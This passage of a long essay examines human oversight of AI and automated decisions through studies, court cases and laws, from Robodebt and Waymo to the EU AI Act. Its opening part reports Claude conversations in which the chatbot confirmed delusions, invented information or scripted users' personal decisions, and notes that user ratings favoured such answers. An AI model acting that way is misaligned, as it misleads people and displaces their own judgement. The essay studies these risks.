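- The user hands over a personal decision or action, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as the chatbot wrote it.

To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. One version of Claude removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger version rated the rest for each of the three problems as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a model could meet it even if it rated every severe case as moderate. The initial filter also removed about a tenth of the conversations that humans considered moderate or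 severe.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot strongly confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe cases of users handing over moral judgements to the chatbot occurred in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations, as did severe cases of users handing over personal actions. When moderate cases are included, at least one of these problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software development.

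These figures are for conversations that could distort someone's judgement. The researchers also looked for evidence that this had happened, and found signs that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then come back to say "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to tell the chatbot. The rates are also per conversation, so they do not show what share of users were affected.

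In most of the affected conversations, users had asked for the verdict or the script, and they seldom pushed back. They may still have been thinking for themselves. People ask friends what to say in a difficult message, and the researchers accept that deferring to someone can be reasonable. The researchers also could not see what users valued or what most of them did afterwards. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that keeping AI as a tool is enough to protect reflection, because some people carried out Claude's instructions even though it had no authority over their relationships.

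### Ratings that reward dependence

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems. The rate fell well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false.

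User ratings are therefore a poor proxy for whether a conversation helped someone to think. If a company trained its models to maximise these ratings, it might teach them to confirm whatever people already believed. The researchers tested this concern on a preference model, which is used in training to predict which answers people would prefer. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit answers that take over a user's judgement. Choosing answers with the preference model did not greatly change the share of such answers. The preference model was less harmful than the user ratings suggested, but it did not correct the problem.

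The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose during the year, especially from about June 2025. The researchers could not say why. New models had come out shortly before, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, and the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed.

### Doctors who go back to working without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, asked whether doctors who regularly use such a system do worse without it.

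Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports on four Polish centres that began using AI routinely in late 2021 and from then on randomly assigned colonoscopies to take place with or without it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 procedures. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of examinations done without AI (145 of 648).

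That is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), HMP Global Learning Network reports. Older patients and men are more likely to have adenomas, so the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The adjusted odds of finding an adenoma after AI was introduced were 0.69 times the odds before. Without adjustment, the ratio was about 0.73, so changes in patients' age and sex do not explain the fall.

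Other changes between the two periods might explain the difference. Random assignment makes it fair to compare examinations with and without AI in the later period, but it doesn't make the comparison between the two periods fair. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more tired or more hurried. The later period also coincided with a wave of COVID-19, which may have affected which patients came.

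The 734 examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a higher rate than in examinations without AI during the same months but lower than before AI was introduced. The doctors' own performance may have fallen by more than the AI could make up, or a heavier workload or a different mix of patients may have lowered the rates both with and without AI. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

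Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. The researchers compared the three months before the centres adopted AI with the three months after, which is a short time to lose a skill learned over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark the screen, and that habit might be easier to break than a lost skill would be to relearn. A convincing replication would follow doctors for longer and include similar centres that had not adopted AI.

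If AI has a similar effect on benefits clerks, their review will protect claimants less over time. Having clerks decide some files without the software might not prevent this. The Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, so if AI did cause the fall, that much unaided practice was not enough to stop it.

### Driverless cars and the limits on where they go

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. It limits them to particular zones and road conditions. Within those limits the software makes every driving decision, so nobody in the car has a chance to think over a turn or refuse it. Remote staff can send guidance when a car gets stuck.

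The cars have a very good safety record. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. That is 82% fewer, or 841 crashes avoided. They were involved in 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

The comparison requires some assumptions. Waymo must report every injury crash, but people do not report all of theirs to the police, so the company raised the human figure to account for the estimated 32% that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

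An independent study found a similar pattern. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared federal reports on automated vehicles with state records of human drivers' crashes. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports the main result, that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police, and says that federal monitoring of automated vehicles needs improvement. Lewinsky's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* adds that the study covered 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes overall, but that the crash rate was not lower in Austin.

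Freeways have been more difficult for Waymo, which began carrying passengers on them in 2025. In *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, Barmann (2026) recounts that some of its cars drove into construction zones in May 2026, and that one passenger wrote of having "felt utterly helpless". Waymo stopped its freeway rides, updated the software and resumed them later in the year. On 5 November three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down.

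On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV had already imposed restrictions and required corrections after the incidents in May. The order will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo says nobody was hurt on Route 101. It also paused freeway rides in other states, but its cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets.

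Waymo's injury record does not show that the DMV was wrong, because the human figures in the comparison exclude freeways. The order also illustrates that a limit on conditions, unlike a limit on place, is only as reliable as the system's ability to recognise when it has reached the limit. Waymo can enforce a ban on freeways with a map, but to enforce a ban on entering construction zones, the car has to recognise them, and that ability failed.

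Limits on where and when driverless cars operate probably make people safer, but they do not give anyone a chance to use their judgement during the journey. Putting a person behind the wheel would restore that chance, but if the person did the driving, it might well lead to more injuries on ordinary streets. A limit's safety record is therefore not proof that it protects reflection, and a safe system may leave its passengers with no way to object.

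People still exercise judgement over Waymo's cars, but from outside and about whole categories of driving. The DMV could withdraw its permission before anyone was hurt. Under the rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars during an incident. This oversight works partly because people can easily see and film a car in a construction zone, whereas a wrongful refusal of benefits happens in private.

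### What workers say they want

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about tasks they did in their own jobs. To let people express more than a yes or no to automation, the researchers created a Human Agency Scale with five levels:

| Level | Role of the person |
|---|---|
| H1 | None; the AI does the whole task |
| H2 | Gives input at a few key points |
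| H3 | Works with the AI as an equal partner |
| H4 | Gives substantial input, without which the AI cannot do the task well |
| H5 | Stays involved throughout |

Workers favoured automating 46% of the tasks, most often because it would free their time for more valuable work. But they generally wanted to stay involved in the process. Equal partnership (H3) was the most commonly preferred level in 47 of the 104 occupations. On nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary.

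The survey took place in the first half of 2025, when few of these workers could have used a capable agent, so many were rating an arrangement they had only imagined. Some may also have wanted to stay involved mainly to keep their jobs, which is reasonable but different from wanting to think a decision over.

A Pew Research Center survey in June 2025 found a similar wish in the wider public. About six in ten American adults said they would like more control over how AI is used in their lives. Pew did not specify what kind of control, so people who wanted to turn off a chatbot and people who wanted a right of appeal could have given the same answer.

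In December 2025 Anthropic published the results of interviews that an AI system conducted with 1,250 professionals. In the main group, 65% described their use of AI as mainly collaboration and 35% as mainly delegation. Anthropic's records of Claude conversations showed a more even split, with 47% collaboration and 49% delegation. The results may differ because the interviews and records covered different people, or because some users rework Claude's answers after a conversation ends. People may also overestimate their own involvement.

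### Wishes and habits

Workers tend to ask for a partnership, while Claude Code's users approve nearly every request and give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. These findings appear to conflict, but the comparison is imperfect because programmers are only a small part of the workforce and can test what an agent has done. Claude Code's users also reject 39% of plans, which looks more like partnership than their approval of 97% of commands.

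Some of the conflict may be real, because reading a request takes effort now, while the benefit is uncertain and comes later. A programmer can want to stay in charge and still, after many requests, approve the next one without reading it. The ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study fit this pattern, since people liked conversations that risked taking over their judgement but rated them poorly once they had regrets.

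Not every approval is therefore evidence that people no longer want a say, and people who ask for a say may not use the form they are given. If the benefits office wants its clerks to be equal partners, an approve button is unlikely to make them so. Version (b) looks like H3 on paper, but it becomes H1 when a clerk accepts every recommendation without reading it.

Users' habits also depend on defaults that someone else chose. New users of Claude Code approved actions one at a time partly because that was the default. Since August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode by default, and in October the company announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Users can switch back, but if many keep the new setting, their behaviour will reflect Anthropic's choice as much as their own wishes.

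## Inquiries, court cases and laws: what happened when people could not object

When a government or an insurer uses software to assess people, those people can rarely change its settings the way a programmer can change an agent's defaults. If the software is wrong, they depend on officials, appeals and courts. Inquiries and lawsuits can show who knew about a problem and who could have stopped it, sometimes from evidence given under oath. They usually follow a scandal, so they are poor evidence of how often such systems go wrong.

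### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people who had received welfare from July 2015 to November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated how this happened.

The software compared the earnings that people on benefits reported every fortnight with the annual figures the tax office had from their employers. If the two disagreed, the department asked the person to explain. If the person did not reply or could not produce payslips, the software usually spread the annual earnings evenly over the year and recalculated the benefit. The law based the payment on earnings in each fortnight, and the software used the average as an estimate of those earnings.

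Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, a total of $26,000, then stops work and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights. In this invented example, the full benefit is $600 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100.

| Each fortnight on benefit | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | $450 |
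| Benefit due | $600 | $150 |
| Apparent debt after 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

The student reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging would have given the right answer for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Commission, explains in *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that many people on benefits do not work standard full-time hours. Students are especially likely to have uneven earnings because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

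Before Robodebt, a mismatch with the tax data was a reason for an official to investigate. The official could ask the employer for payroll records and work out the earnings fortnight by fortnight. Robodebt removed most of this work and left people to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old. The early letters did not give the phone number of the team handling the cases. Without the investigations, the department could start roughly 20,000 cases a week, about as many as it had previously started in a year.

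### Why the warnings failed

Late in 2014, before the scheme began, a lawyer in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal to Cabinet the following year said no new legislation was needed. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. Morrison rejects the finding.

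Staff objected too. In early 2017, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department to explain that the scheme was charging people money they did not owe, but the scheme continued.

Some of the people affected appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Terry Carney, a law professor on the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that an average alone could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its method. Rulings at that level settled only the individual case and were private, so other people with the same kind of debt did not hear of them. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite numerous tribunal decisions against averaging and several inquiries by oversight agencies. The Commission found that officials had misled one of those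 agencies, the Commonwealth Ombudsman.

In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, gave the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful. The department never asked the firm to finish it. Early in 2019, Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the government recalculated it as zero, which left the court with nothing to decide. A second challenge, by Deanna Amato, ended that November when the government conceded that her debt was unlawful.

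The law therefore gave people ways to object, and some who objected won. But the department could cancel one person's debt and keep using the same method on everyone else. Taylor understood the fault but had no power to correct it, while senior officials who had that power were under pressure to deliver savings. An appeal protects only the person who brings it unless somebody has a duty to look for the same mistake in other people's cases.

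APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) recounts that in 2020 the government settled a class action, cancelled all debts that relied on averaging and apologised. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

Robodebt is a poor example of a responsibility gap as Matthias defined it, because the software did not learn and anyone could have predicted its mistakes by doing the calculations by hand. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct. People were responsible for the scheme throughout, but for four years nobody held them to account.

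### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud over childcare benefits between 2004 and 2019. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that officials sometimes demanded back a family's entire benefit because of a tiny mistake. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove a €200 contribution of her own might have to repay all of it. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families.

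The tax office used a risk model to choose some of the applications its staff would check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and it gave staff no reasons for a high score. NL Times (2020) reports that parents also got no explanation when they lost their allowances.

Many parents went to court, although DutchNews.nl (2023) writes that they had no opportunity to appeal. Until October 2019, however, the country's highest administrative court held that the law required full repayment. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) criticises the judges as well as ministers, officials and parliament itself. Like Colleen Taylor, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, objected from inside her organisation. In March 2017 she wrote a memo saying that the office had treated a group of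 parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors set it aside. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

Robodebt performed one calculation, and the Dutch model only ranked applications. Neither was an AI agent, so a rule against autonomous agents would have permitted both. Their narrow scope did not protect anyone, because officials treated the output as proof or as grounds for suspicion and held any doubt against families. Limiting the software's authority would have protected people better. For example, the Australian government could have required an official to establish a person's actual fortnightly earnings before any debt took effect.

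### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

American courts are now considering a similar complaint about a private insurer. UnitedHealth is the largest provider of Medicare Advantage, the private version of public health insurance for older Americans. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth.

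The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these predictions to stop paying for care that patients' own doctors considered necessary. An investigation by the health news site STAT, summarised in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, reported that managers had set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. If applied to a single stay of 20 days, that target would let an employee depart from the prediction by less than five hours. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

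In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, Wendell Potter (2026) responds to viral posts about an AI "with a 90% error rate". That number comes from the complaint, which alleges that more than 90% of appealed refusals are reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those figures, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and about 180 reversals. The error rate for the other 99,800 could be much lower, since people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. The low appeal rate is still worrying, because if even a tenth of those 99,800 refusals were wrong, nearly 10,000 patients would have lost care without anyone correcting the mistake.

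Independently of the plaintiffs' account, a US Senate subcommittee reported in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating more of its reviews at the time, but these facts do not show that nH Predict caused the increase or that the additional refusals were wrong.

No court has yet decided whether the main allegations are true. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several claims but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts with patients (Becker's Payer Issues, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents in six of the seven disputed categories, at least in part (Becker's Hospital Review, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to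 hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). That August, the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). Almost three years after the families sued, the court had not decided whether they could represent other patients. A lawsuit can bring out documents that a patient could never obtain alone, but it takes far too long to help someone who needs care this month.

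### Petrov and the Patriot crews

Military cases show what it takes to object when there are only minutes to decide. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet centre that watched for American missiles by satellite. The computer reported one launch, then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

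Petrov later explained that he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and that he did not fully trust a new system. In a 2013 BBC interview, he added that another group of operators had seen no missiles, although his instructions were to rely on the computer. He also thought it helped that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education. He was far from certain, and had to wait about 23 minutes to be sure no missiles were coming.

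In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile, and the Tornado's system for identifying itself as friendly was not working. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, which made it harder for the crew to check with anyone else.

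Eleven days later, another Patriot battery shot down an American Navy jet and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). After the first accident, commanders had ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare them. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The standby rule had limited the system's authority, but the officer lifted it without realising that the system would then fire without further human approval.

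Petrov had more time than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, as well as another source of information and some understanding of how his system might fail. His computer could not launch anything without people further up the chain of command, and he could call the warning false without disabling a weapon. The Patriot crew believed a missile was coming at them, so waiting seemed likely to get them killed. Their mistake resulted partly from other people's decisions about training, equipment and the rules for classifying targets. Blaming the crew alone would have made them a "moral crumple zone", meaning people who take the blame for a failure they only partly controlled.

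These cases prove little about whether people or machines judge better. People cite Petrov as an argument for human judgement only because he was right to dismiss the alarm. A warning from him might not have led to a launch anyway, since his superiors would have had to believe it too. People also sometimes err when the machine is correct. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer had recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending to attack.

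### The right to a human decision in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people some protection against decisions like those of Robodebt. Under Article 22, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

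The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an office could add a clerk who approves everything and then argue that a person made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit rating agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave the applicant a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. Under that argument, the applicant could not have found out how the score was reached, because the bank could not explain it and SCHUFA would not disclose how it had weighted the data. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

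The ruling matters for version (b) of the benefits office, in which software recommends and a clerk approves. If clerks nearly always follow the recommendation, the office can't avoid Article 22 just by pointing to their signatures. In a 2023 case about drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal likewise looked at what the human reviewers had done and found their involvement little more than symbolic. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a system used their data, and that a company can't meet this duty by handing over a complicated formula.

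These rights still depend on a claimant knowing that software was involved, realising that the result may be wrong and having the energy to complain. Very few patients in the UnitedHealth case appealed, according to their own lawyers, even though they had a right to.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts the duty on the companies that build and use a system, so it does not rely on complaints. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include those that public bodies use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Developers must design such a system so that the people who oversee it can:

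- understand its abilities and limitations, and watch for signs of failure;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 also requires organisations using the system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together these duties come close to the conditions for meaningful human control. However, the duties do not require a person to approve every decision, and they set no minimum time for a review. A benefits office could give its clerks a course on automation bias and an override button and still expect them to review three hundred files a day. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether this counts as the necessary support.

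None of this applies yet to the benefits office. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, credit and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The EU postponed the duties partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for technical standards on how companies should comply. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

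Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but she doesn't welcome the delay. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. Someone who thinks the Act is too weak could make the same criticism, since waiting for a standard does not settle how much authority or time a reviewer needs.

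The Act might not have covered Robodebt even if it had been in force in Australia. It defines an AI system by its ability to infer how to produce outputs, and its introductory text excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Dividing a year's income by 26 is such a rule. Article 22 of the GDPR is wider because it covers any automated decision, however simple the software. A crude calculation can harm people as much as an advanced model can, so a law meant to preserve their ability to object should depend on what a decision does to them.

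### Do oversight duties work?

Ben Green's 2022 review of forty-one policies, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, found three common approaches. Some policies restrict solely automated decisions. Some require that officials remain free to depart from the software's advice. Others require human involvement to be "meaningful", which usually means that reviewers must understand the system and have the authority to overrule it. Green doubts that such oversight gives people real control, based on research into how people use algorithms.

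Green's second criticism is that oversight rules can do harm. They make a government more willing to adopt a faulty system, because a person will supposedly catch the errors, and they let officials and suppliers blame that person when errors get through. He would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review and reject the plan.

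The review covers what policies require, and its evidence about behaviour comes from other people's studies, many of them laboratory experiments. Later research supports parts of the argument. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants did not follow an algorithm's advice any more than a human expert's, which counts against a simple version of automation bias. In the second experiment, with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group. This did not happen in the third, with 1,345 civil servants, which took place soon after the childcare benefits affair. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, reviewers can improve, but here it took a national scandal, and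 the effect may fade.

In a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. A reviewer sees one application at a time, and discrimination may be visible only in the pattern across hundreds of them. An office that wants to detect it needs someone to examine the totals as well as the individual applications.

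There is also evidence that companies use human involvement to avoid regulation. Since 2023 New York City has required employers to publish a bias audit if they use software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked the websites of 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Outsiders cannot tell whether the others broke the law, because some may not have used such software, and an employer can conclude that the law does not apply to it if it decides that its managers still exercise enough discretion.

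None of these studies compares offices before and after a duty like Article 14 takes effect, so they cannot show whether the law will help. The delay to 2027 gives researchers time to collect data from before the duty applies. They could record how often reviewers overrule a system, how often they are right to do so and how many people appeal, then see what changes once the duty is in force.

### A supplier that sets the limits

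In all these cases, either the organisation using the system or a law determined how far to rely on it. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disputed whether a supplier may also set limits. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

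American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed them to do things its ordinary customers could not, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the defence department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

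On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work, or might use emergency powers to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The Defense Department then cancelled its contracts with the company and began removing Claude from its systems.

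Anthropic's limits were weaker than the dispute made them seem, because they existed only in a contract. The company could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use. It could object only by refusing to supply the model, and Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. A government may therefore be able to get around one company's refusal by using another supplier, just as a minister can replace one reluctant clerk. Refusal would be a stronger check if all the leading developers refused the same uses.

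Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues against such limits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses. His argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a firm that can veto a use it finds immoral could later veto one that the public wants. But a supplier often knows better than its customer where a product fails. Engineers can refuse to certify a bridge for heavy lorries without taking over transport policy. Anthropic's point about unreliable weapons resembles theirs, while its point about surveillance is closer to a political judgement, which a legislature would have a better claim to make.

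The courts have not agreed either. On 27 August Rita Lin, the judge in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She noted that the department was free to choose another supplier. She also found that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the government installed it, and that the government had conceded the model was no riskier than any other AI whose workings are opaque.

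On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government in a separate case under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to block uses the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A company with no access to installed copies still trains the next version, and its customers cannot easily inspect what it has taught the model to refuse. A contractual restriction is easier to break than one trained into a model, but everyone can read it and argue about it.

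On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree to do so. Morse expected this because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

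## Economic evidence: what limits cost and what they save

The Defense Department wanted Anthropic to remove its limits because they ruled out uses the department considered worthwhile. Critics of limits in general make the same complaint with much larger benefits in mind. They say that limits slow economic growth and delay cures, and that competitors who accept no limits will take the lead.

### The objection from progress

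Even a short delay to a large benefit is expensive. Suppose AI could raise world income growth from 2% to 5% a year. A one-year delay would leave income about 3% lower in every later year, for as long as the faster growth lasted. In today's world economy, 3% is more than $3 trillion a year.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people that AI could be dangerous, has since argued against waiting too long to build superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, rather than to Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

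His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below 97%. The result depends heavily on how much life AI would add. If it added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

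Few people who want limits want to wait forever, so it is more useful to ask how long to wait. Under Bostrom's assumptions, about one person in 40 dies each year. If launching today carried a 20% risk, waiting a year would raise life expectancy only if that year's safety work cut the risk to about 18% or less. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the danger soon passes, and very slow progress also favours one because waiting achieves little.

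Bostrom's conclusion supports limits more than the 97% figure suggests. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to develop it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version of the model, researchers test the system repeatedly, and the best policy is to launch sooner if it passes and later if it fails. This policy works only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on a bad result.

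The model counts only people who are already alive. Extinction would also prevent all future generations, and Bostrom cites his 2003 work, which showed that very long delays can be best for those generations if they reduce the risk of extinction. A note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* explains that he had planned to analyse this perspective too but set it aside. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also weighs delay against danger. Its author was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and people who cared only about their own survival would accept a higher risk.

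The mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's model implies that older people should be more impatient than younger ones, because they have less time to wait. But Häggström, writing at 58 in *Full speed ahead*, says the race to superintelligence threatens his chances of reaching 65. Someone who expects safety to improve a lot during a delay can accept Bostrom's calculations and still want to wait.

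This argument is about how quickly companies develop and release the most capable systems. It has little relevance to the benefits office, because continuing a family's payments during an appeal does not delay the development of a cancer drug.

### Human review as a bottleneck

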